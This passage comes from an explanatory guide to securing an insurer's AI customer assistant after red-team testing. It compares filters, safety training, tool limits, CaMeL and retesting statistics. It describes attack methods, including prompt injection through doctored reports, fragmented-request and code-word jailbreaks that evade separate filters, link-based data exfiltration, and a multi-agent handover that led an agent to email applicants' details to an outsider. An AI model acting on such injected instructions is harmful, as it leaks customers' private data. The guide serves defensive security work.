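Laws for model developers deal mostly with other dangers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce risks that could affect society as a whole and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes further duties for developers, including audits, outside evaluators inside the companies and limits on the pace of development. Even if a developer complied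 with all of these, the insurer's assistant could still give claim files to strangers.

The AI Act also covers applications. A company that builds an assistant on someone else's model and offers it under its own name will usually count as its provider, and must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Much heavier duties apply to high-risk uses, which include assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about burst pipes is probably not high-risk, but the insurer would have to reassess that if it used the assistant to help price health cover.

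Operators can also be liable for what their assistants tell users. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about claiming a reduced fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

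## Strengthening the filters and the model

The ownership check will stop the lookup tool from opening other customers' files, but it won't stop a customer from talking the assistant into promising cover she doesn't have, or a doctored report from changing what the assistant tells her. The insurer needs better filters or a better model to prevent failures that depend on the text the assistant reads.

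The insurer can rewrite instructions, build dialogue flows, and buy or train filters on its own. Only the model's developer can change the model's safety training or the data it learned from, unless the insurer runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and modify. The measures below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

### Clearer instructions

Better wording helps when the instructions leave it unclear what the insurer wants. "Discuss only insurance" doesn't settle whether the assistant may explain how to dry out a flooded carpet. "Never reveal another customer's details" doesn't cover what the assistant should offer a son who asks about his mother's claim. A clearer instruction would have the assistant explain how his mother can authorise him, which helps an honest son more than a bare refusal.

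Rewriting the model's instructions takes an afternoon, plus time to retest. The model also has to process them in every conversation, so at 100,000 conversations a day, 300 extra words add at least 30 million words to the daily load. The effect on protection is hard to predict. In NVIDIA's scan of its sample bot, general instructions raised protection in some categories and lowered it in others.

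Because an attacker's text can override them, instructions are a reasonable answer to the off-topic poem, but not to a leak of claim files.

### Fixed dialogue flows

A dialogue flow suits a narrow type of request that should always get the same response, such as a change of bank details. Staff have to write and update each flow, and customers with unusual problems get a rigid answer.

The weak point is the label that triggers the flow. Software often assigns it by comparing the message with stored examples, so an attacker may avoid the label by wording the request to resemble a different example. A message that contains two requests may get a label for only one. The testers can check how much wording matters by writing the same request in 20 ways and counting how many trigger the flow. They should also test requests placed in documents, because a flow that responds to the customer's message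 won't react to instructions in the plumber's report.

### General-purpose moderation models

Moderation models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and the open model WildGuard, are already trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. An application builder can install one in days. It addresses red-team findings about material that would be harmful in almost any application, such as threats or help with weapons, and it may catch familiar jailbreaks.

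Wang and colleagues compared moderation models with other guardrails on protection, delay and usefulness. They ran nine kinds of attack against two small models, Llama 3 and the older Vicuna. The percentages in this table are averages across the nine kinds of attack.

| Guardrail | How it works | Attacks that succeeded on Llama 3 | On Vicuna | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.7% | 64.9% | |
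| Llama Guard | Classifies the request | 22.7% | 50.6% | Little protection |
| SelfDefend (direct version) | A second LLM looks for harmful parts of the request | 16.0% | 24.0% | Blocked 22.1% of harmless requests that look harmful |
| GradientCuff | Measures how the model reacts internally to the request | 14.8% | 41.1% | Slow, and needs access to the model's internals |
| GuardReasoner | Reasons about the request before it classifies it | 13.5% | 15.6% | Slow, and uses the most memory |
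| SmoothLLM | Sends randomly altered copies of the request and takes a vote | 30.3% | 53.7% | Made Llama 3 less safe on average |

Llama Guard seems to prevent almost no successful attacks on Llama 3, mainly because the model already refused most of what the filter would have caught. On Vicuna, which refuses less, it prevented about 14 successes per 100 attacks. GradientCuff did much worse on Vicuna because it relies on the protected model's reactions. A supplier's figures therefore apply only to the model it tested.

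The averages also include the multi-message attack that got past nearly every guardrail. Without it, the average on Llama 3 would be 15.2% with no guardrail and 3.7% with GuardReasoner. An insurer might get close to these lower averages by limiting conversations to one message, but its customers would be unlikely to accept that.

Most of the guardrails added about half a second of delay at most. Running a filter after the model answers takes longer than running it on the request alone, but gives the filter more information. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of harmless but harmful-looking requests when it checked only the request, and fewer than 5% when it also checked the answer.

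These filters were poor at catching prompt injection. Wang and colleagues tested five of them on 203 injections, and between 51% and 91% got through, depending on the filter. A moderation model checks for harmful subjects, and neither an instruction to approve an invoice nor another customer's address is one. Both models are old, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between designs.

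### Filters trained on the application's own policy

If many unrelated wordings get past a general filter, the insurer can train one on its own rules. Anthropic did this for chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method:

1. People write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Buying restricted chemicals is forbidden, for example, and explaining school chemistry is permitted.
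2. A model without safety training writes thousands of requests and answers of each kind.
3. Software translates, rephrases and disguises these examples, and another model invents new attacks.
4. The developers train two filters on the results, together with ordinary harmless text. One filter reads requests. The other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.
5. They set the blocking thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible without exceeding a chosen rate of false blocks.

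The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of forbidden content. If an insurer trained a filter only on stolen claim details, the filter would probably block anyone who mentions a claim. The insurer's permitted list should include the legitimate requests from the red-team test that look like attacks.

Anthropic tested the filters on attacks with disguises that were not in the training data. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% is high partly because the researchers had discarded attacks that failed even on a model with no safety training. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, and refusals rose more for harmless chemistry questions. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

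The first prototype was far too strict, refusing about 44% of traffic. An estimated 183 active testers attacked it for more than 3,000 hours, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, Anthropic's later summary mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, so the design could still be broken.

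Sharma and colleagues found that trained filters stopped more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests than ordinary models instructed to act as filters. They tried three versions of the instructed filter, one with 32 worked examples. The trained filters also cost less to run, because a small trained model could replace a large instructed one.

The insurer could train such a filter on an open model, but would need people to write the rules, check the examples and retrain the filter whenever the policy changes. The filter may also miss attacks unlike those in its training data.

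### Filters that read the question and answer together

Two separate filters can each pass their part of a conversation that is harmful as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited this in Anthropic's filters. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through innocent text and has the model reassemble them. In the other, the model answers in code words that make sense only to someone who has read the question. For example, if a customer and the assistant had agreed on a nickname for a neighbour, a reply that used it to discuss the neighbour's burst pipe would look harmless by itself.

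Disguises of this kind also make the model less capable. One cut a Claude model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49.0%. This loss of ability gives some protection against weapons research, which needs accurate answers to hard questions. It wouldn't protect the insurer, because copying out an address takes very little ability.

Anthropic's remedy was a single filter that checks each part of the answer together with the question. It needed 50% more computation than the two separate filters, so Anthropic put a filter that needs less computation in front of it. This first filter checks everything and passes on anything suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flagged conversation gets a closer check instead of a refusal.

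In the final version, the first filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter. At that rate, the larger filter would check about 5,500 of the insurer's 100,000 daily conversations.

| Design | Cost, compared with separate filters | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
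|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attack messages | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The counts are small enough for luck to matter. At the rate for separate filters, testers would have expected about four weaknesses in 226,000 messages, so finding two isn't strong evidence of a better design. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 messages, which is stronger evidence, although the questions and rewards changed between tests.

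The 3.5% is a share of the earlier filters' compute, not the model's. Anthropic estimates that the new system uses roughly 1% of the model's compute in total, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filters.

Anthropic also reports that the new system made 87% fewer false refusals than the 2025 filters. Most of that drop probably didn't come from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the separate filters with new thresholds for their comparison, and the rebuilt filters refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the version without a probe.

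Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the reward programme found some universal jailbreaks for the version with two ordinary filters, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

The insurer can buy or train a filter that reads both sides of a conversation, and put a cheaper filter in front of it. It can't add a probe to a rented model, because only the developer can access the model's internal activations. This limits its defences, because the probe and the larger filter tended to miss different attacks. Two external filters missed more of the same attacks, so a second filter would add less protection than a probe.

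### Further safety training of the model

When an attack works on the bare model, the model's developer can collect examples, pair them with the desired responses and train the model to give those instead. This is the right fix for a new kind of jailbreak, or for a model that follows instructions in documents too readily, and it benefits every application that uses the new version.

The measured benefit varies a great deal. With no guardrail, attacks succeeded on Vicuna nearly three times as often as on Llama 3, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Vicuna's weaker safety training. The models differ in other ways too. Sharma and colleagues made a closer comparison on a random sample of prompts from their red-team exercise:

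| Defences | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and an input filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Safety training made little difference here because skilled testers had written the prompts to get past a model's refusals. Many had changed their questions so much that even the model without safety training gave no useful answer. The sample is therefore weak evidence about plain requests, which safety training handles much better. Newer models can also be much more resistant to attack. In Anthropic's browser pilot, they withstood every attack in the original test without extra safeguards, though it is hard to tell how much of this came from safety training and how much from greater general ability.

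The insurer has to do little more than retest when it receives a better-trained model, but it can't choose when that model arrives or what it fixes. If the insurer runs an open-weight model, it can do the training itself. It would then have to repeat the whole red-team test, because further training can weaken the model's existing refusals, even when the new examples are harmless.

Training doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse the requests it should, and it can make the model refuse legitimate ones. It also can't teach the model which customer owns which file.

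### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill in the first place. This is most attractive for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off its filters and train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall it.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's engineers had noticed that the model became steadily better at hacking as training went on. They traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and reinforces its successes. Moonshot removed both but kept general coding, Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

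Moonshot then measured the effect, which developers rarely do. It gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted a success if the model could use the flaw to run code of its choice within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
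| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model kept about five-sixths of its 57-percentage-point gain over K3.

One reason is that the model, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, is K3 with much more training on top, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The other reason is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skills. A model that can follow how a large program handles memory, find a mistake and test a repair already has most of the skills it needs to exploit the mistake. Removing those skills would have made the model worse at the work Moonshot's customers want.

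The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, still has plenty of cyber ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The model performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that push hacking ability beyond what already exists, not to make the model harmless. By that standard, the removal may have mattered, because without it the model would have scored higher than DeepSeek's on Moonshot's test instead of lower. Removal also hurts defenders, who can use the same skills to find flaws in their own software.

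An application builder can't remove anything from a model that someone else has trained. The closest the insurer can come is to keep customers' files out of any data it uses to train a model or filter, because a model may later repeat what it learned. That wouldn't have prevented the leaks in this test, because the assistant read the files during the conversation.

### Matching the measure to the cause

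The right choice depends on which of the four causes the engineers found in the logs.

| Cause | What can help | What won't help | In the insurer's leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A flow or filter at the unguarded point | A better guardrail somewhere else | Nothing checks who owns a file before the lookup tool opens it, and an output filter acts too late to do so |
| Misconfigured | Correcting the setting | A more accurate filter, whose verdict the application would also ignore | The output filter is still on its trial setting |
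| Badly tuned | A new threshold, or training on the insurer's own examples. If the model misjudged the request, clearer instructions or safety training | A general filter for harmful subjects | The retrieval filter let a doctored report through |
| Unable to see the relevant information | A filter that reads both question and answer, or one that also receives the customer's identity | A stricter threshold, or more training on the same incomplete information | The output filter doesn't know who is logged in |

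Misconfiguration takes the least work to fix but is easy to overlook, even for specialists. During Anthropic's red-team exercise, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The output filter had flagged the answers correctly, so retraining it would not have helped. A programming error had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after each flag.

The insurer could improve its output filter a good deal by switching on blocking and giving the filter the customer's identity and the list of files she may see. The filter could then search each draft for names, addresses and claim numbers from any other file the assistant has opened. This should catch most details copied word for word, but it would miss a reply that mentions only a flood next door in March, or one that writes an address in a form the filter doesn't recognise.

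At 100 attacks a day and a success rate of 8%, the assistant leaks about eight times a day. If the improved filter caught 90% of those leaks, nearly 300 a year would still get through. Blocking a reply also doesn't undo the lookup. The other customer's file stays in the text the model is working from, and the attacker can ask for it again in the next message. The assistant still has access to every customer's file, however good the filter becomes.

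## Limiting what the application can do

The insurer can take that access away. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." Engineers can instead assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and design the rest of the application so that a fooled model does little harm.

These limits are applied outside the model, so they also work with a rented model, and they don't depend on recognising attacks. Suppliers often advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, but Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls that a failing grade by the standards of web security. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack that the filter misses.

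### OWASP's 2026 ranking

OWASP used to rank the risks to LLM applications by practitioners' judgment alone. For the 2026 list, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers sorted the 6,639 that contained enough detail, the project's co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote the larger share so that one noisy year of data could not override the judgment of hundreds of people.

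Excessive agency, which means that an application has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third. According to Invicti, the vote and the incidents both supported the rise. This is good evidence that such applications cause damage, but it doesn't show how much damage each remedy prevents.

Larry Maccherone, a software executive whom ReversingLabs also quotes, doubts that more gates and approval steps will make agents secure. He argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is new each time the agent runs, so companies should get better at detecting failures and adapting to them. This is a reasonable objection to approving an agent's behaviour as a whole, but it applies less to an ownership check, which only has to evaluate one request at a time. Learning from failures also does not protect the first customer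 whose file leaks.

### Six kinds of limit

The easiest way to limit the application is to remove a tool, or part of one. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an assistant that only needs to read email but uses a tool that can also send it. Developers may also try out a tool, choose a better one and leave the old one connected. The insurer's claims tool might be able to edit bank details because staff also use it. Customers change those details by telephone, so engineers can remove the function from the assistant's version without inconveniencing anyone.

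Access checks in ordinary code, such as the ownership check, control the remaining tools. OWASP recommends checking every request this way, because records can leak through a single unchecked route.

A check can contain a mistake, so it is safer if the tool never has access to everyone's files. Many tools log in to a database with one account that can read every user's records. If the lookup tool instead uses the current customer's permissions, the database won't return another customer's file even if the tool's check fails.

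Spending limits reduce the damage from actions the assistant is allowed to take. With a limit of £150 per customer per month, an attacker with one account can take at most £150 a month, even after 1,000 attempts. If each of the insurer's 100 daily attacks came from a different account and all succeeded, the loss could reach £15,000 that day. A single limit on all the assistant's refunds would be harder to set, because attackers could use it up and leave honest customers waiting.

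Human approval suits actions that are hard to reverse, but the approver has to be someone other than the possible attacker. Asking the customer to confirm a refund would help if a doctored report had triggered it, but not if the customer were the one cheating. A member of staff should decide, and the approval screen should show the claim record rather than the assistant's summary, because an attack that manipulated the model could also make its summary misleading.

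Finally, engineers can keep untrusted text away from the part of the application that chooses actions. The assistant needs the plumber's report to answer customers' questions about it. One model can read the report and return only the cause and cost of the damage, while a second model, which never sees the report, decides which tools to use.

### The insurer's assistant, redesigned

Here is how the insurer could combine these limits:

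1. When a customer logs in, the website ties the session to her customer number. The application attaches that session to every tool call, and the model can't change it.
2. The lookup tool has no field for a name or customer number. The model can only request a list of the current customer's claims and choose one from it.
3. The claims database checks again that she may see the file, as the policyholder, a joint policyholder or an authorised broker. It gives the same reply for a forbidden file as for one that doesn't exist, so nobody can use it to discover valid claim numbers.
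4. The document search covers only general policy wording and her own files. Otherwise it might return a passage from a stranger's claim that the lookup tool would have refused to open.
5. Each conversation starts without any memory of other customers' conversations.
6. The refund tool accepts only her own claims. The payment system calculates the most she could be owed and sends anything unusual to staff.

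Suppose the tester who posed as a relative tries again and completely convinces the model. The model still has no way to request the relative's file, and the database wouldn't release it anyway. The model can invent an address, but it can't reveal one it has never received. As long as the code and the records of who may see each file are correct, nothing the model writes can cause the leak through the assistant's tools.

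Other harms remain possible. Someone with a customer's stolen password can read that customer's files. A divorced husband may still have access to the joint policy because nobody updated the records. A customer's claim file may contain the name and address of the neighbour whose flat her burst pipe flooded, and the ownership check will allow access to the file because the claim is hers. The insurer would have to remove such details from the copy the assistant reads.

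A doctored report can also still affect the answer to the customer who asks about it. It might make the assistant give her a scammer's telephone number or send her private details elsewhere. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes chatbots that attackers trick into putting a customer's data into a web link or image address. The data reach the attacker when the customer clicks the link or her browser loads the image. The insurer can prevent this by allowing only links and images that point to its own website.

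### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their six patterns on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each pattern makes the agent less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
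|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a permitted action that the customer didn't want |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
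| Dual LLM | One model uses the tools. Another, without tools, reads untrusted text, and the first handles its answers without seeing them | Change those answers |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and uses models without tools to read text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence earlier steps, such as a database search |

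Most of these patterns assume that the user is honest and that the attack comes from someone else's text. Action selection and context minimisation can also limit attacks by the user, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest both for a furniture shop's customer service chatbot. They also recommend that the chatbot have no access to other customers' data during a session, or that customers enter their credentials before it acts on an order.

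That example assumes the shop's own staff wrote the documents the chatbot reads. The insurer's assistant reads reports from plumbers, so it also needs a design pattern that separates untrusted text from the choice of actions.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, implements the code-then-execute pattern. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to refund whatever the insurer still owes her for the plumber's repair.

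1. A "privileged" model reads her request, but not the report, and writes a short program. The program fetches her claim, gets the repair cost from the report, subtracts what the insurer has already paid and requests a refund.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the report and returns the cost.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
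4. Before each tool call, security policies written in ordinary code check those labels and allow or refuse the call.

If the report contains hidden instructions to open a neighbour's file, the interpreter won't open it, because the program has no such step. The report could still include a false cost of £900, but a policy can use the labels to block any refund based on an outsider's document until staff approve it.

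CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add new actions to the program, although it may affect which of the planned steps run. The guarantee assumes that the user's request and some of the tools are trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the user's first message as one of the system's three main gaps. CaMeL can also enforce rules about data, but somebody has to write those rules.

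This gap matters to the insurer because 150 of its 200 attack goals used typed messages. If a customer asks for a stranger's file, CaMeL will treat that as a legitimate request and plan how to fulfil it. The insurer would still need the ownership check to stop the leak.

A user can also weaken the guarantee by accident. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies switched off, the agent wrote a program that turned whatever the file said into tool calls, and the injection worked. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

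### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as email and banking, with prompt injections planted in the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted it to teams of agents and tested five models. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, even without security policies.

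Most of that improvement came from two older models. The rate for GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The newer GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test can't show how much CaMeL would help it against attackers who adapt.

All the attacks that still succeeded exploited a handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction. CaMeL kept it from influencing the first two agents, but the coordinating agent copied the summary, with the instruction inside, into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

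The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately between agents, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against the new version. If the insurer uses one agent to read reports and another to issue refunds, it will also need to send instructions and data separately between them.

On a second benchmark, made up of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. One reason is that the privileged model has to plan before it sees what the tools return, so it can't easily change the plan.

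Other tests differ on how much limiting an application reduces its task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL nearly eliminated attacks in its original AgentDojo tests while keeping task performance comparable. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared an adapted version of CaMeL with its own, less strict design. The adapted CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the less strict design completed 59.

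Some of the difference may come from the set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add detailed descriptions of what each tool returns before CaMeL became reasonably useful, and the SecureClaw researchers were testing a rival to their own system. The insurer might lose less because its requests are fairly predictable, but it would have to measure that on its own customers' questions.

### Meta's Rule of Two

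Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler rule that a team can apply before it writes any code. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If an agent needs to read untrusted text, access private data and take actions that could do harm, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. The aim is to stop an injection in hostile text from reaching private data and then causing a harmful action. This assumes that the team has classified the agent correctly and that the sources it trusts are trustworthy.

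The insurer's assistant has all three properties, because it reads plumbers' reports, opens claim files and issues refunds. Passing refund requests to staff would remove most of its ability to change things. Limiting it to general policy questions would remove its access to private data.

However, the rule wouldn't have prevented the claim-file leak. Meta's examples mostly involve agents that work for a trusted user, where the danger is that data will reach someone else. In the insurer's case, the user may be the attacker, so an ordinary reply is enough to leak a file. An assistant that couldn't issue refunds might seem to satisfy the rule and still show one customer another's claim. Meta says the rule supplements, rather than replaces, the principle of giving software as few permissions as possible.

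### Harmful text, tired approvers and lost usefulness

Limiting an assistant's tools does little to prevent text that is harmful in itself. An assistant with no tools can still insult a customer, explain something dangerous or promise her insurance cover she doesn't have. According to Invicti, misinformation came near the bottom of OWASP's practitioner vote but near the top of its incident record, so this is a significant exception.

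Human approval can fail because people get used to saying yes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta mentions users who confirm a warning without reading it. Suppose 2,000 honest customers a day request a refund and 8 attackers manipulate the model into requesting one. Staff who review every request would see only 1 bad one in 251, and a reviewer who approved them all would be right more than 99% of the time.

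A better design would have the payment system approve refunds that match its records and send staff only the rest. If that left 50 honest requests and the 8 bad ones, staff would need to refuse about 1 in 7. They would have more time for each request and more reason to read it carefully.

Some limits reduce the application's usefulness more than others. Removing an unused function doesn't reduce it at all. The ownership check reduces it slightly, because a son who helps his mother with her claim must first get her authorisation on record. With a fixed list of actions, the application can't help any customer whose problem the developers didn't anticipate. It makes sense to start with the limits that honest customers won't notice, and to consider something as strict as CaMeL only if serious attacks still succeed.

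### Findings that call for limits first

If the harm requires a tool, and either ordinary code or a person can reliably tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, the insurer should limit the application before it tries a better filter. AIVSS similarly advises constraining the deployment.

| Finding | What to do first |
|---|---|
| A tool returned a record that the user had no right to see | Check ownership in code and use the customer's own permissions |
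| A tool can do something that the assistant never needs to do | Remove that function |
| Text in a document caused the assistant to take an action | Keep the document away from the model that chooses actions |
| Someone talked the assistant into an action that is hard to reverse | Check the request against the records and send exceptions to staff |
| Many small permitted actions could add up to a large loss | Set a limit for each customer |
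| The assistant wrote something false, offensive or off-topic, without using a tool | Improve the instructions, filters or model instead |

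## Retesting the fix and watching it in use

These limits take time to build, and a manager who wants claim lookup back sooner may ask for a quicker fix. Suppose the insurer's engineers leave the lookup tool as it is and retrain the filters on the 16 attacks that leaked another customer's data. On a test copy of the assistant, they rerun the original 200 attacks, then run 200 new ones of the same kind, and staff read every response.

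| Test | Leaks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks, before the fix | 16 of 200 | 8% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| Original attacks, after the fix | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| New attacks, after the fix | 11 of 200 | 5.5% | 3.1% to 9.6% |

The leak rate on new attacks is less than a third lower than the original 8%, and that difference could easily be luck. A manager who saw only the first two rows would probably still approve the fix, because leaks there fell by seven-eighths and even the upper end of the new interval is below the insurer's 5% limit.

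### Why repeating the old attacks isn't enough

The engineers trained the filters on some of the same attacks they used to test them. A filter can pass such a test by detecting phrases or layouts that the testers happened to use but that real attackers may not use.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two systems may differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The insurer's 1% describes only the 200 old attacks. Real attackers will write their own, so the 5.5% is a better guide to the risk.

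Keeping some of the old attacks out of the training data doesn't solve the problem if they all came from the same source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained attack classifiers on 18 collections of harmful and harmless prompts. Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt. One classifier's AUC was 99.7% on unseen prompts from the collections it was trained on. When Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on that one, the AUC was 91.2%. Across four language models, testing on prompts from the training collections overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

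Part of the reason is that each collection has a recognisable style. Another of Fomin's classifiers identified which collection a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If a collection contains only attacks, a classifier can label every prompt in it correctly by recognising the style. Fomin tried several standard remedies, and none closed the gap. The insurer should therefore have some of the new attacks written by people who haven't seen the old ones.

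Rerunning only the 16 attacks that worked would be even more misleading. If each had a 50% chance of success, about eight would fail the second time even with no fix.

To check a fix, testers need to repeat the attack enough times to rule out luck. An attack that works 70% of the time has less than a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. An attack that works 10% of the time would have to fail 29 times in a row to meet the same standard. The leak through the lookup tool worked in 7 of 10 attempts, but its true rate could be as low as 40%, so six failures in a row would be safer than three.

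The old attacks are still worth repeating, because any that work prove that the fix is incomplete. Here, two do.

### How many attacks it takes to detect an improvement

With the retrained filters, the rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 8% to 5.5%. The 95% interval runs from a drop of about 7.4 points to a rise of about 2.4, so the test hasn't shown a general improvement.

It was never likely to. If the true rate really had fallen from 8% to 5.5%, two tests of 200 attacks would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. Select Statistics, a consultancy, gives a formula for the number of attacks needed in each test:

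n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 8% and 5.5%, the formula gives about 1,580 attacks in each test, nearly eight times as many as the insurer ran. With 200 attacks in each test, the insurer could expect to detect only a fall from 8% to about 2% or lower.

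Running the new attacks on both versions of the assistant greatly reduces the number needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, so that differences in difficulty between questions add less noise. Suppose 16 of the 200 new attacks work before the fix and 11 work after it, with 10 working both times. Six attacks then work only before the fix, and one works only after it. The rates are still 8% and 5.5%, but the interval for the fall narrows to about −0.1 to 5.1 points. With that much overlap, about 430 new attacks would be enough.

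Running both versions also guards against crediting the fix for a drop in the attack success rate that came from the new attacks being less effective than the old ones.

Repeating each attack also helps, and takes less work than writing new ones. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice cuts the variance of the result by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Reworded versions of the same attack don't count as independent. Miller found that, on a reading test with several questions about each passage, treating those questions as independent made the margin of error look a third of its true size.

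### Adaptive testing

In an adaptive test, the testers change their attacks according to what the defence blocks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, covers 12 published defences. For most of them, the attack success rate was near zero in the original tests but above 90% against adaptive attacks. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one set of harmful requests, fixed attacks against its best set of layered filters succeeded 0% of the time, while an adaptive attacker succeeded 71% of the time.

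The insurer could run its own adaptive test like this:

1. Tell the testers what the engineers changed and which attacks used to work.
2. Let them practise on half of the attack goals for a fixed time, such as 40 hours each, and see every result.
3. Stop all changes to the attacks and the filters, then run the attacks on the other half of the goals.
4. Record how long each tester worked as well as the success rate.

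The second half is needed because testers can fit their attacks too closely to the examples they practise on. CAISI also held back some tasks in the hijacking tests described earlier. The model had resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor did, but the new attacks, developed in a simulated office, also worked in the three other settings. A real attacker may therefore not need to know much about the insurer's system.

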